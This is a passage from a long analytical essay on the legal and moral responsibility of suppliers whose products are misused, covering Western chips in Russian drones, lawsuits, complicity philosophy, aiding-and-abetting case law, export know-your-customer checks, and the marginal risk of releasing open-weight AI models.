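To win such a case, a victim has to connect the company's carelessness to one particular explosion, which requires showing that the chip in that weapon came from the defendant. The plaintiffs' lawyers visited all five sites and photographed chips with TI and Intel markings, but a logo doesn't show which sale a chip came from, and some branded chips are counterfeit. Ukraine's intelligence database, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, lists 6,377 components from 214 weapons. It is good evidence of what a type of missile usually contains, but much weaker evidence of what was in a particular missile that exploded.

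Investigators have started to work on this gap. Hunterbrook Media's *How Western Tech Powers Russia's War Against Ukrainian Civilians* describes an investigation by two non-profit groups, the Independent Anti-Corruption Commission (NAKO) and the International Partnership for Human Rights, as the first in their series to tie components to specific attacks. The attacks they studied included the strike on Rzhyshchiv.

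The defendant's carelessness must also be the reason the chip reached the weapon. In 2024, *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine*, a report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, found that TI, Intel, AMD and Analog Devices had been slow to detect sales to "entities of concern". This suggests that their checks were poor in general, but a plaintiff would still need to show that better checks would have stopped the chip in question, and that Russia had not bought it before 2022. Such an early purchase is more plausible for a drone launched in March 2023 than for a missile fired two years later, and a date code showing that the chip was made after 2022 began could rule it out.

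Much of the necessary evidence, if it exists, would be in the companies' sales records. Euromaidan Press reports that when investors asked TI to track where its chips end up, its board replied that complete traceability was "unachievable". Even if that is true, a strict causation rule can favour the maker with the worst records, because its victims have the least chance of tracing a part to it.

Courts have sometimes helped plaintiffs who can't tell which of several defendants harmed them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly and one hit a man in the eye. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court let a woman sue the makers of a drug her mother had taken decades earlier, with each maker liable according to its share of the market. Neither solution fits chips well. Both hunters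 were careless, but a chip may have reached Russia without any carelessness by its maker. The chips in a missile also do different jobs, unlike the drug, which was the same whoever made it. TechRadar's *Ukrainian intelligence exposes 35 firms* reports that Ukraine named 35 companies as the source of 63 of the 140 critical components in one new Russian missile, and no single market covers them all.

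In August 2026, six weeks after the Texas ruling, another group of Ukrainians sued over a product with fewer rivals. Their complaint, DiCello Levitt's *Kovalenko et al. v. Ubiquiti Inc* (2026), is against an American maker of networking equipment over drone attacks on civilians. DiCello Levitt's *U.S. Tech Company Ubiquiti Sued for Allegedly Supplying Russia's Human Safari* lists claims for negligent entrustment (handing something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it), defective design, public nuisance, and aiding and abetting. The products are radio bridges, pairs of antennas that carry data between two points. In Hunterbrook Media's *Ubiquiti*, a Ukrainian communications officer estimates that the company made 80% of the Russian radio bridges they had observed. Hunterbrook discloses that an affiliate has discussed possible lawsuits with litigation firms. If the officer's estimate is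 roughly right, the plaintiffs will find it easier to argue that Ubiquiti made a difference. They may find it harder to show that a bridge was used in a particular attack, because the antennas stay with the operators and are not left in the wreckage.

Regulators don't have to prove any of this, but the US Commerce Department has fined only six firms over exports to Russia since January 2025, for a total of $5.6 million, according to YAC News.

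### "If we did not sell it, someone else would"

Many suppliers give a simpler reason for thinking that they are not to blame. Philosophers call it the replaceability argument, and it has four steps:

1. If we stop selling the part, another seller will offer an equivalent one.
2. The builder will then make just as many weapons, just as good and just as soon.
3. So our sales make no difference to the harm.
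4. It is not wrong to sell something if the sale makes no difference to the harm.

Some parts are easier to replace than others. Small motors have many makers, while programmable logic chips, which engineers can configure for a particular task, have far fewer. NAKO researcher Vyshnivska says in an opinion piece, *Why Ukrainians Are Suing American Tech Giants Over Russian Weapons*, that Russia and Iran lack good domestic alternatives to Western microchips. A Russian vendor told Hunterbrook that there was "no alternative" to Ubiquiti's bridges. But the growing share of Chinese parts in the Geran-2 suggests that Russia can replace many Western parts, at least given a few years.

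Switching to even a good substitute takes time or money. A different chip may need a new circuit board and new software, which engineers then have to test. At Russia's late-2025 rate of 3,000 Shahed-type drones a month, a redesign that stopped production for a week would mean about 700 fewer drones, unless the factories caught up later. A more expensive part also means fewer drones for the same budget. The effect of a lower-quality part is harder to assess. A drone with worse navigation may miss a power station and hit the houses next to it, so a worse part doesn't always mean less harm to civilians.

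These costs shrink as the builder adapts. But a deeper problem with the argument is that several sellers can make it at once, each relying on the others.

Suppose a factory builds 1,000 drones a month, and each needs one part. Three makers supply 30% of these parts each, and small sellers supply the remaining 10%. If one maker withdraws, the factory loses 300 parts, but the other sellers replace 90% of them, so it builds only 30 fewer drones. Each maker can therefore conclude that its own withdrawal would achieve little. But if all three withdraw, the factory loses 900 parts, and if the small sellers can replace only half of them, it builds 450 fewer drones. This is more than three times the effect of one withdrawal because each maker had assumed that the other two would help fill the gap.

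The table adds a case in which two makers withdraw and others fill 75% of the gap.

| Makers that withdraw | Missing parts | Share others replace | Fewer drones | Effect of the last maker to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 300 | 90% | 30 | 30 |
| Two | 600 | 75% | 150 | 120 |
| Three | 900 | 50% | 450 | 300 |

A maker's effect is therefore 30 drones a month if the others keep selling and 300 if they have already stopped. Economists sometimes divide up a joint result using the Shapley value, which averages each participant's effect over every order in which they could have acted. Here it is 150 drones a month for each maker. The right number to use depends on the decision being made. A maker deciding alone should probably expect to prevent about 30 drones a month, while a government deciding whether to bind all three should expect to prevent 450. This is a good reason to prefer common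 rules to individual withdrawals, especially since competitors who agree to cut off a buyer may violate competition law.

A supplier might also say that one carton of parts is too little to matter. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) considers a shop that orders chickens in batches of 25. Most customers who buy a chicken change nothing, but one in 25 triggers the next order, so on average each purchase leads to one more chicken. The same reasoning would apply to a distributor that reorders motors by the carton. *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2019) replies that real supply chains have stocks and waste that absorb small changes, so the chance that one purchase triggers anything can be much smaller than the average suggests. A missing carton might not affect a drone factory with a large stockpile, but it would if the stockpile ran out, and a supplier rarely knows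 how close the factory is to that point.

### Whether taking part is wrong anyway

Even if replacement is complete, so that a sale makes no difference, the sale might still be wrong. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams (1973) describes George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. George is offered a job researching them, and if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. Someone who judges acts only by their results has to tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored the importance of George himself doing the work, against his deepest commitments.

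Some suppliers are in George's position. If a chipmaker that keeps good records and answers investigators' questions withdraws from a market, it might leave that market to a competitor that does neither. This is a serious argument against pulling out of a whole country, but a much weaker one for filling a suspicious order, since the chipmaker can refuse that order and keep serving its other customers.

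Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, was sceptical of people who refuse to take part in a harm only to keep their own hands clean. But he also rejected the idea that very small harms don't count. He imagined 100 bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm. His example suits a company whose parts are spread thinly over thousands of weapons. It doesn't cover cases where another supplier would have provided the part, because if a bandit leaves a bean in the bowl, the villager gets to eat it.

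Derek Parfit came closer to the supplier's problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference, yet it would be absurd to say that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. He limited the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so that it would not include bystanders. In the factory example, the three makers together account for 450 drones a month, and none can escape responsibility by pointing out that the other two were also selling.

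The comparison is imperfect because Parfit's shooters know what they are doing, while a chipmaker may be three or four intermediaries away from the weapon. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz holds each member of the Allied bomber crews who burned Dresden accountable for deliberately joining in, even though one crew more or less would hardly have changed the result. On that view, a trader who knowingly fills a drone factory's order is accountable even if ten others would have filled it. A chipmaker that sells to an honest-looking electronics company has not joined in, even if the chip later ends up in a weapon.

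The replaceability argument is therefore strongest for a supplier deciding whether to give up a large lawful market to stop a small illegal flow. It is weak when the supplier has good reason to suspect a particular customer, because the supplier would lose little by refusing the order and would knowingly risk contributing to the harm by filling it.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

AI developers discuss the same issue under the name of marginal risk, the harm a product adds beyond what was already possible without it. More exactly:

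marginal risk = expected harm if the supplier releases the product − expected harm if it does not

Expected harm is the severity of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over a stated period. A part's marginal effect is the expected harm with the part minus the baseline, which is the expected harm without it. In the factory example, the baseline of 970 drones a month includes the other two makers' sales, so one maker's parts have a marginal effect of 1,000 − 970 = 30 drones a month.

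In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the idea to open-weight models. They argued that showing a model could help someone do harm was not enough, because a search engine or an existing program might help just as much. At the time, they found too little research to say how much risk open models added beyond that of earlier technology.

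Whether the part made a difference depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose criminals using a new open-weight model would carry out 160 successful frauds of a certain kind each year.

| Baseline: what criminals could use otherwise | Frauds in the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and books only | 100 | 60 |
| Hosted models as well | 130 | 30 |
| Open-weight models already published as well | 150 | 10 |

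If a rival will publish an equally capable model in three months anyway, the new model's marginal risk falls further, to two or three frauds in total. All these figures are correct, but they measure different things.

A baseline that moves with each release can also hide a large increase. If ten developers publish models one after another, and each model adds 10 frauds a year to the previous level, each developer can truthfully say that its own model added little, even though together they added 100 frauds a year. This resembles the mistake in the factory example, where each maker measured its effect against a world in which the others carried on.

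Every drone needs its own motors, so when one maker withdraws, the remaining sellers have to produce more, and they may not manage it. But anyone can copy a model's published weights at almost no cost. If three developers have equally capable models and only one publishes, misusers have all they need, and the other two achieve at most a delay by holding back. Each release is then like one of the two fires, sufficient on its own. This strengthens the replaceability argument for a developer whose model is no more capable than those already available. But the argument doesn't excuse the first developer to publish a dangerous capability, because nobody else has yet supplied that capability.

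The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A developer choosing whether to publish needs a realistic forecast of what others will do, though it has an interest in predicting that they will publish too. A government writing a rule for every developer should compare a world where all of them publish with one where none do. A court hearing a negligence claim, like the one in Dallas, compares what the defendant did with what a careful company would have done.

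## What the supplier knew and intended

A supplier can contribute to an attack without knowing it. Whether others may blame it, or a court may punish it, depends largely on what it knew and wanted when it made the sale. One hypothetical seller can illustrate the five states of mind that matter most.

### Five states of mind

Marta sells about 10,000 small electric motors a year online, mostly to hobbyists and film crews. Nobody has ever told her that a customer misused one. But newspapers have reported for years that armed groups build drones from hobby parts. Misuse is therefore foreseeable even if Marta never thinks about it, because a sensible person in her trade would expect it to happen eventually.

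Then an investigator writes to Marta that soldiers recovered armed drones last year containing five motors with her shop's label. The motors have no serial numbers, so neither she nor the investigator can work out who bought them. Marta now knows of a general risk. If next year is like last year, at least one in 2,000 of her motors will end up in a weapon, but she can't tell which ones.

Next, a police officer shows her photographs of a workshop where one of her customers fits grenades to drones. She now knows that a particular buyer misuses her product. When he orders 40 more motors, she fills the order at the normal price. She doesn't want anyone to get hurt, and would be just as happy if he used the drones to film weddings.

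Suppose instead that the police never came. The same customer pays through an unrelated car-hire firm and wants delivery to a phone shop near a border, much as Islamic State's buyers did. Marta suspects what the motors are for, but when her assistant offers to look up the address, she tells him not to. This is wilful blindness. Under the test the US Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer and then had a lawyer search for patents without telling him about the copying. If Marta had been too busy to check the address, she would have been careless but not wilfully blind.

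Finally, Marta intends the misuse if she wants to help the customer arm his drones. She might recommend a motor that can lift a heavier grenade, or relabel the box as crop-sprayer parts. She can intend the misuse even if she isn't certain it will happen, for example if she sends motors to a group she supports without knowing whether it will ever fly a drone.

Like Marta after the investigator's letter, the developer of an open-weight model usually knows that some people will misuse the model but not who they are. A host that leaves an account open after identifying it as a fraudster's knows about a particular user.

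### When a seller becomes an accomplice

In the United States, a supplier's secondary liability often depends on whether it "aided and abetted" the wrongdoer. Judges have long disagreed about whether a knowing sale is enough. *United States v. Falcone* (1940) concerned merchants who sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a seller must in some way make the buyer's crime his own, and the Supreme Court upheld the result. Judge John Parker took the opposite view in *Backun v. United States* (1940). He thought someone who sells a gun to a man he knows is planning a murder could hardly escape conviction by showing he charged the full price.

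In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court moved closer to Hand, at least for companies that serve the general public. The case arose from a 2017 attack in which a gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under the Antiterrorism Act, which allows injured Americans to sue anyone who aids and abets international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family said the companies had known for years that the group used their platforms to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda. It also said their algorithms had recommended the group's posts.

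Congress had told courts to follow *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a woman kept the books for her partner, a burglar who killed a man during a break-in. She was liable for the death although she wasn't there. Under that case, a plaintiff must show three things:

1. Someone else committed a wrong that caused an injury.
2. The defendant was generally aware, when it helped, of its role in an illegal activity.
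3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

The justices accepted that the family had alleged the first two, but unanimously held that the companies had not knowingly given substantial assistance to the attack. The companies had treated Islamic State like other users, and nobody alleged that it had planned the shooting on their platforms. At most, the companies had failed to remove the group, and the family could identify no duty to cut off customers who misuse a service. The justices also said that judges should weigh help and knowledge together, so that less of one requires more of the other. A company that merely fails to act is liable only if the evidence of both is strong. Otherwise, the justices feared, the platforms would be liable for every attack Islamic State committed anywhere in the world.

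In *Reading Minds*, Mentzer (2025) interprets the decision as resting on the principle that people aren't usually liable for inaction, although the justices also discussed the state of mind an accomplice needs. This interpretation matters for parts sellers because shipping a carton is an action, so Marta can't say that she only failed to stop misuse.

Wilful blindness came up at the hearing. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* records Justice Clarence Thomas asking about a man who lends a gun to a friend he knows to be a mugger and murderer, "not knowing and not wanting to know" what the friend will do with it. Twitter's lawyer said this would not be aiding and abetting, because the lender also had to be generally aware that he was assisting illegal activity. This seems too generous to the lender, who knows what his friend does and has chosen not to ask.

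In 2025 the Supreme Court applied the same principles to goods that makers sell through intermediaries. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, Mexico sued seven American gunmakers over weapons that traffickers bought in the United States for drug cartels. Mexico's basic complaint was that the makers had not taken reasonable care. But a federal statute protects gunmakers from most suits over crimes committed with their products, unless they knowingly broke a gun law. Mexico therefore had to argue that the makers had aided and abetted illegal sales by retail dealers. It alleged that they kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, imposed no controls such as a ban on bulk sales, and designed and marketed guns to appeal to cartels, including a pistol with an image of the Mexican revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

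The Supreme Court unanimously rejected all of this. The makers sold to independent distributors, which sold to the dealers. Mexico did not name the rogue dealers or explain how a maker two levels up would know who they were. Failing to police dealers was an omission, as in the Twitter case, and guns that cartels like may also appeal to law-abiding customers. The Court had little doubt that the makers knew some dealers were selling illegally, but an ordinary merchant does not become an accomplice just by knowing that some of his customers will misuse what he sells. Marta is in that position after the investigator's letter, and so are most of the chipmakers whose parts turn up in Russian drones.

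The law is less clear when the seller knows which buyer is the problem. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the opinion, doubted that selling to a known rogue dealer on the same terms as everyone else could ever be enough to make the seller liable. She contrasted such sales with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so this one was buying at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods. It continued after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction because it had actively encouraged a crime it knew about.

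Marta did much less when she filled one order for 40 motors at the normal price. On Kagan's reasoning, she might not be an accomplice, even though she had seen photographs of the workshop. She could still be breaking other laws, because knowingly supplying equipment to a group that the US government has designated as terrorist is a crime whatever the supplier's purpose.

Lower courts have since looked for something unusual in how the supplier dealt with the wrongdoer. In *Atchley v. AstraZeneca UK Limited* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court allowed victims of the Iraqi militia Jaysh al-Mahdi to continue suing makers and suppliers of medicines and medical equipment. The militia controlled Iraq's health ministry. The victims alleged that the companies paid it bribes, typically 20% of a contract's value, and added free goods off the books that it could sell on the black market. They also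 alleged that the companies' agents finalised contracts in a building where armed fighters walked around and "Death to America" slogans hung in the halls. There has been no trial, so the judges assumed that these allegations were true. Although the goods were medical, the judges thought the way the companies had supplied them was far from ordinary business. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later relied on the decision when it rejected claims against two cryptocurrency companies over Hamas's October 7 attacks, quoting the appeals judges' statement that general knowledge of helping a terrorist organisation is not enough.

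A blunt warning may not be enough for liability either. The Second Circuit's *Ashley v. Deutsche Bank Aktiengesellschaft* (2025) concerned, among other things, two Pakistani companies that lawfully made fertiliser for farmers. According to the complaint, US military leaders concluded that about 1% of the companies' output of one fertiliser reached insurgents in Afghanistan, who used it in around 80% of their improvised bombs. The companies refused to add a colour or smell that would help border guards detect it, although the US government offered to pay. In January 2013 an American general urged executives at Standard Chartered, the companies' bank, to stop serving them, saying this would save American lives. The bank kept serving them. Victims sued it, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claims. The bank was one step further from the bombs than the fertiliser companies, so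 the ruling doesn't establish whether the companies themselves would have been liable. But the military's figures show that a small diverted share can do enormous harm, so a supplier who knows only the size of that share knows very little about the consequences.

### Copyright and human rights cases

In copyright law, knowing that a particular customer is infringing is no longer enough to make a supplier liable. The music industry sued Cox Communications, an internet provider, because its subscribers were illegally sharing songs. A monitoring company had notified Cox of more than 160,000 instances, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but the industry thought this inadequate. Stohr's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* reports that a jury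 found Cox had wilfully enabled subscribers to copy more than 10,000 works and awarded $1 billion, or almost $100,000 per work.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, an internet provider. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended that infringement. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the provider induced infringement or tailored its service to infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) traces these two routes to earlier cases. In 1984 the Court protected the maker of the Betamax video recorder because people could also use the machine lawfully, for example to watch a programme later. In 2005 it ruled against Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software and had marketed it to users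 of Napster, a service known for pirated music. Neither route applied to Cox, because it had not promoted infringement and internet access has many lawful uses.

The appeals court had held that a provider is liable if it keeps serving a customer it knows will infringe. The Supreme Court rejected that view. It also seems to have abandoned the broader test of "knowledge plus material contribution", according to Ochoa (2026) in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. Mayer Brown takes a similar view in *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026). Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent, but objected that the majority had needlessly ruled out liability for ordinary aiding and abetting and had left providers with little reason to keep cutting off repeat infringers.

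If judges applied the same rule to parts, Marta would not be liable even after the police officer's visit. Wilful blindness would make no difference, because it substitutes for knowledge, and knowledge would not be enough. A general-purpose component has many lawful uses by definition, so a supplier could rarely be said to have tailored it to misuse. That reasoning does not cover the flight computers that a Chinese manufacturer builds specifically for Russia's Alabuga drone plant. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to sue AI companies over users' copyright infringement. But Cox is a copyright case, so it does not settle how careful a company must be to avoid physical injury, which is a question of negligence.

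The allegations of intent were much stronger in the Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). Members of Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement, said that Cisco had built a surveillance system for the Chinese authorities to use against them. As Sotomayor summarises the complaint, Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it, so the government turned to American companies. Cisco's marketing promised to tailor the system to the campaign against Falun Gong, and its engineers in California designed tools that identified individual members from their internet activity. Officials then arrested and tortured thousands of them. If this is true, Cisco itself adapted the system for the persecution, so this was not a case of someone diverting a general-purpose product.

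Cisco still won, for reasons unrelated to what it knew or intended. The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which allows federal courts to hear foreigners' claims for violations of international law. In June 2026 six justices held that the statute does not let courts create new rights to sue. They said only Congress can do that, particularly where a lawsuit could affect foreign policy. Because the plaintiffs had no right to sue over the persecution itself, they could not sue Cisco for aiding it. One plaintiff also sued two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which applies to anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. Eight justices agreed that this does not cover people who only help the torturer, though two of them did not accept all of the majority's reasoning.

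The decision ends aiding-and-abetting suits under both statutes, except possibly for a few old offenses such as piracy. It does not affect negligence claims under state law. The Ukrainians who sued chipmakers in Texas brought such claims and lost on causation.

### Careless suppliers

A company can be negligent without wanting to help anyone commit a crime or actually knowing about one. But American judges are reluctant to make companies protect strangers from other people's crimes. Negligent entrustment is one of the exceptions. Under this doctrine, a supplier is liable if it gives something to a person it knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously, and that person then injures someone. A typical case is lending a car to someone who is drunk.

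In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), a Missouri woman phoned a gun shop and begged it not to sell a gun to her daughter, who had schizophrenia. Two days later the shop sold the daughter a gun, and she killed her father within hours. The Missouri Supreme Court allowed the mother's claim to proceed even though the shop had treated the daughter like any other customer, which might have protected it from a charge of aiding and abetting.

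The claim is harder to make against a manufacturer several steps away from the misuse. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to hold gunmakers liable for shootings with illegally trafficked guns. The judges accepted that a maker might have a duty to stop supplying a distributor if it knew, or had reason to know, that the distributor was consistently selling large numbers of guns into the illegal market. But the plaintiffs had no evidence of that, and the court held that general statistics about trafficking were not enough.

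On this reasoning, a victim would have a good negligent entrustment claim against Marta after the police officer's visit. The strange payment and delivery address could also support a claim because they gave her reason to know, even without proof that she deliberately avoided the truth. The investigator's letter alone probably could not support one. The Ukrainians suing Ubiquiti also rely on this doctrine. Judges developed it for physical objects such as cars and guns, so it is uncertain whether they would extend it to an account on a hosted AI model.

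The component parts doctrine usually protects suppliers from claims that the finished product was defective. Under the American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of product liability law, the maker of a part is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially helped integrate a sound part into the finished product's design, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Otherwise the maker of the finished product is responsible for it, because a company that sells screws or resins can't be expected to understand the engineering of everything its customers build.

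Courts have applied the doctrine even when the supplier knew what the buyer was making. DuPont sold Teflon to Vitek, a small company in Texas that used it in jaw implants. DuPont had warned Vitek that it did not make Teflon for medical use, and that Vitek would have to rely on its own testing. The implants broke up in patients' jaws, Vitek went bankrupt and the patients sued DuPont. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in 1996 because the Teflon was sound and DuPont had not helped design the implants.

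Marta would lose some of this protection if she redesigned a motor mount so that a drone could release a grenade. Similarly, an AI developer whose engineers help a customer build a model into a product has less protection than one that only publishes the weights. But the doctrine is a defense only against claims about defects, so a court that accepts a motor maker's defense still has to decide whether the maker was careless in choosing its customer.

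### Suppliers convicted of war crimes

Criminal courts have convicted suppliers who knew what their customers were doing but did not necessarily share their aims. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, supplied Saddam Hussein's government with more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The textile industry uses thiodiglycol in dyeing, but it is also a main ingredient of mustard gas, which Iraq used against Iranian forces and its own Kurdish citizens. Van Anraat said he had thought the chemical was for textiles. The judges did not believe him, because he had supplied so much of it and had tried to conceal where the shipments were going.

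In 2005 a court in The Hague sentenced van Anraat to 15 years in prison for complicity in war crimes. An appeals court raised this to 17 years, and in 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court cut six months from the sentence because the proceedings had lasted too long. Prosecutors did not have to show that he wanted anyone to be gassed, because Dutch criminal law treats a person as intending a result if he knowingly accepts a considerable chance of it. But the courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide, because that charge required him to know of an intention to destroy the Kurds as a group, and the evidence did not show that he did.

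A British military court reached a similar result in Hamburg in 1946. Bruno Tesch's firm sold Zyklon B, a pesticide for fumigating buildings and clothing, to the SS, which used it to murder people in concentration camps. The court sentenced Tesch and his deputy to death for supplying the gas knowing how the SS used it. It acquitted the firm's technician, a subordinate with no evident power to stop the sales.

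Both firms dealt with a murderous state for years, so these cases offer little guidance on a chipmaker whose products pass through several intermediaries that look legitimate. But they show that other courts have chosen a different rule from Hand's. International law is also divided. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted people who knowingly assisted a crime, while the statute of the International Criminal Court requires a helper to have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it.

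### Moral complicity

Philosophers disagree about this too. In *Complicity*, Kutz bases accountability on deliberately taking part, which is close to Hand's rule. On this view, Marta is plainly complicit when she picks out a motor to lift a grenade. Her complicity is less clear when she fills the order from the workshop in the photographs, because she means to sell motors and what happens afterwards is not part of her plan. Yet it would be odd if not caring about the victims excused her.

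*On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin, avoids this problem. In their view a person is complicit if she voluntarily does something that contributes to another's wrong, and knows or should know that it does. She need not share the wrongdoer's purpose, although sharing it makes her more blameworthy. They combine the factors roughly like this:

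blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility covers how freely the person acted and how much she knew. Badness is how bad the main wrong is, and contribution is how far her act advanced it. Nobody can measure these precisely, but invented numbers can show how the formula works. Suppose the badness of a grenade attack is 10 and Marta's contribution is 0.2. If her responsibility is 0.1 after the investigator's letter, her blame is 0.1 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.2. If the police officer's photographs raise her responsibility to 0.9, her blame rises to 1.8, although she still does not want to harm anyone. If she acts with full responsibility and a shared purpose of 3, her blame is 2 + 3 = 5. A supplier who could not have known anything has zero responsibility and so deserves no blame, however terrible the attack.

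Lepora and Goodin accept much of the objection that almost everyone becomes complicit in something, as when farmers feed armies or phone companies connect calls between criminals. But they treat complicity as a reason against acting that other reasons can outweigh. They discuss the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, where people responsible for the killings controlled the camps and diverted aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other aid workers stayed because the refugees needed them. Those who stayed may have been complicit and still have done the right thing. A fertiliser company could similarly defend its sales by pointing to the farmers who depend on them, but that would not justify refusing to add a colour or smell that somebody else had offered to pay for.

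On this account, people can reasonably blame suppliers whom American courts would not treat as accomplices. This is partly because blame comes in degrees, while a company that aids and abets a killing can owe all the damages for the death. Judges choosing between full liability and none have good reason to set a high threshold. A lower threshold could make banks, shippers and internet providers drop any customer who seemed slightly risky, including many who had done nothing wrong. Judges also need evidence of what a company knew, and they are wary of creating duties that legislatures have not imposed.

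None of these reasons shows that an indifferent supplier has behaved well. Kagan wrote that responsible manufacturers might well put constraints on their distributors, though failing to do so did not make the gunmakers accomplices. After the investigator's letter, Marta can't tell which of her customers builds weapons without asking questions. If she decides not to ask because she fears the answer, she is close to wilful blindness.

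## Know-your-customer checks

A know-your-customer (KYC) check is an organised set of questions that a seller uses to find out, before supplying a product, who the buyer is, who the final user will be, and what that user will do with it.

Each of these questions is harder to answer than the one before. A buyer can prove its identity with a passport or a company registration. The final user may be only a name the buyer typed on a form. No document can prove a future use. The customer who fits grenades to drones could show Marta a genuine passport and truthfully say the motors are for himself. ams-OSRAM knew which Hong Kong firm had bought its motion sensor and which Chinese company was supposed to use it, but the sensor still ended up in a Geran-2.

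The term "know your customer" comes from banking. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records and report large cash transactions, and after the September 11 attacks Congress also made them verify the identity of anyone who opens an account. Banks now also report suspicious activity. According to Gibson Dunn's *BSA/AML, Sanctions & Export Controls Enforcement and Compliance Annual Update* (2026), the cryptocurrency platform Paxful marketed itself as not requiring know-your-customer checks and gave outsiders fake anti-money-laundering policies. It pleaded guilty in December 2025 and agreed to pay $4 million.

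A parts seller may see only one order from a customer, so its checks depend more on what it asks at the time than a bank's do. A bank can compare each payment with years of earlier ones on the same account.

### The US procedure

US law gives exporters of ordinary goods a procedure for checking customers, most of which comes from BIS, the export control agency, but does not require them to identify every customer as a bank must. Suppose Marta works in the United States, and an Istanbul trading company she has never heard of orders 400 motors.

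The exporter first classifies the motor. If it is on the Commerce Control List, she may need a licence, depending on the destination. Most ordinary goods are not on the list, and exporters call them EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They usually need no licence, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* warns that the catch-all control can still apply.

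Next, Marta looks up the trading company and anyone else involved in the order in the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several government blacklists, including the Entity List. She should also research the company, since it is new to her.

Then she looks for red flags, which are facts about an order that suggest diversion. BIS lists 29 of them, including a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer who turns down routine installation or training, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. Quantity can also be a red flag, as when an order contains enough parts to service a hundred aircraft of a certain type but the country has only two. Marta might ask why a trading company wants 400 drone motors and who its customers are.

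An exporter who finds a red flag has to ask about it and then review all the information again. She can go ahead if there is a convincing explanation. Otherwise she should refuse the order, or send the US Bureau of Industry and Security what she knows, for example in a licence application, and wait.

Finally, she keeps the records, normally for five years. Records can matter even for small items. When the camera maker FLIR got a licence to send a $1,000 thermal camera to its Chinese subsidiary for demonstrations, one condition was that the subsidiary record each demonstration. The subsidiary did not, and BIS later charged this as a separate violation.

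### What counts as knowledge

The catch-all control, like several other export rules, depends on the exporter's "knowledge", which the regulations define broadly. According to a footnote in BIS's *Order Relating to Container Manufacturing Ltd* (2026), knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials may infer this awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning the facts. An exporter can therefore break these rules with a state of mind that would not make it an accomplice under the Supreme Court's recent decisions.

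The duty to ask questions is limited, though. If no red flag has come to the seller's attention, BIS says the seller may generally rely on what the customer says without verifying it, so Marta doesn't have to hire an investigator for every order. But she can't avoid red flags by arranging not to see them. BIS gives the example of a firm that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from mentioning the end use, and says it would usually treat such a policy as an aggravating factor. A firm can also be liable for what its employees know. If Marta's assistant looks up the phone shop near the border and doesn't tell her what the search turned up, BIS may treat Marta's business as knowing too.

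### Extra checks for Russia

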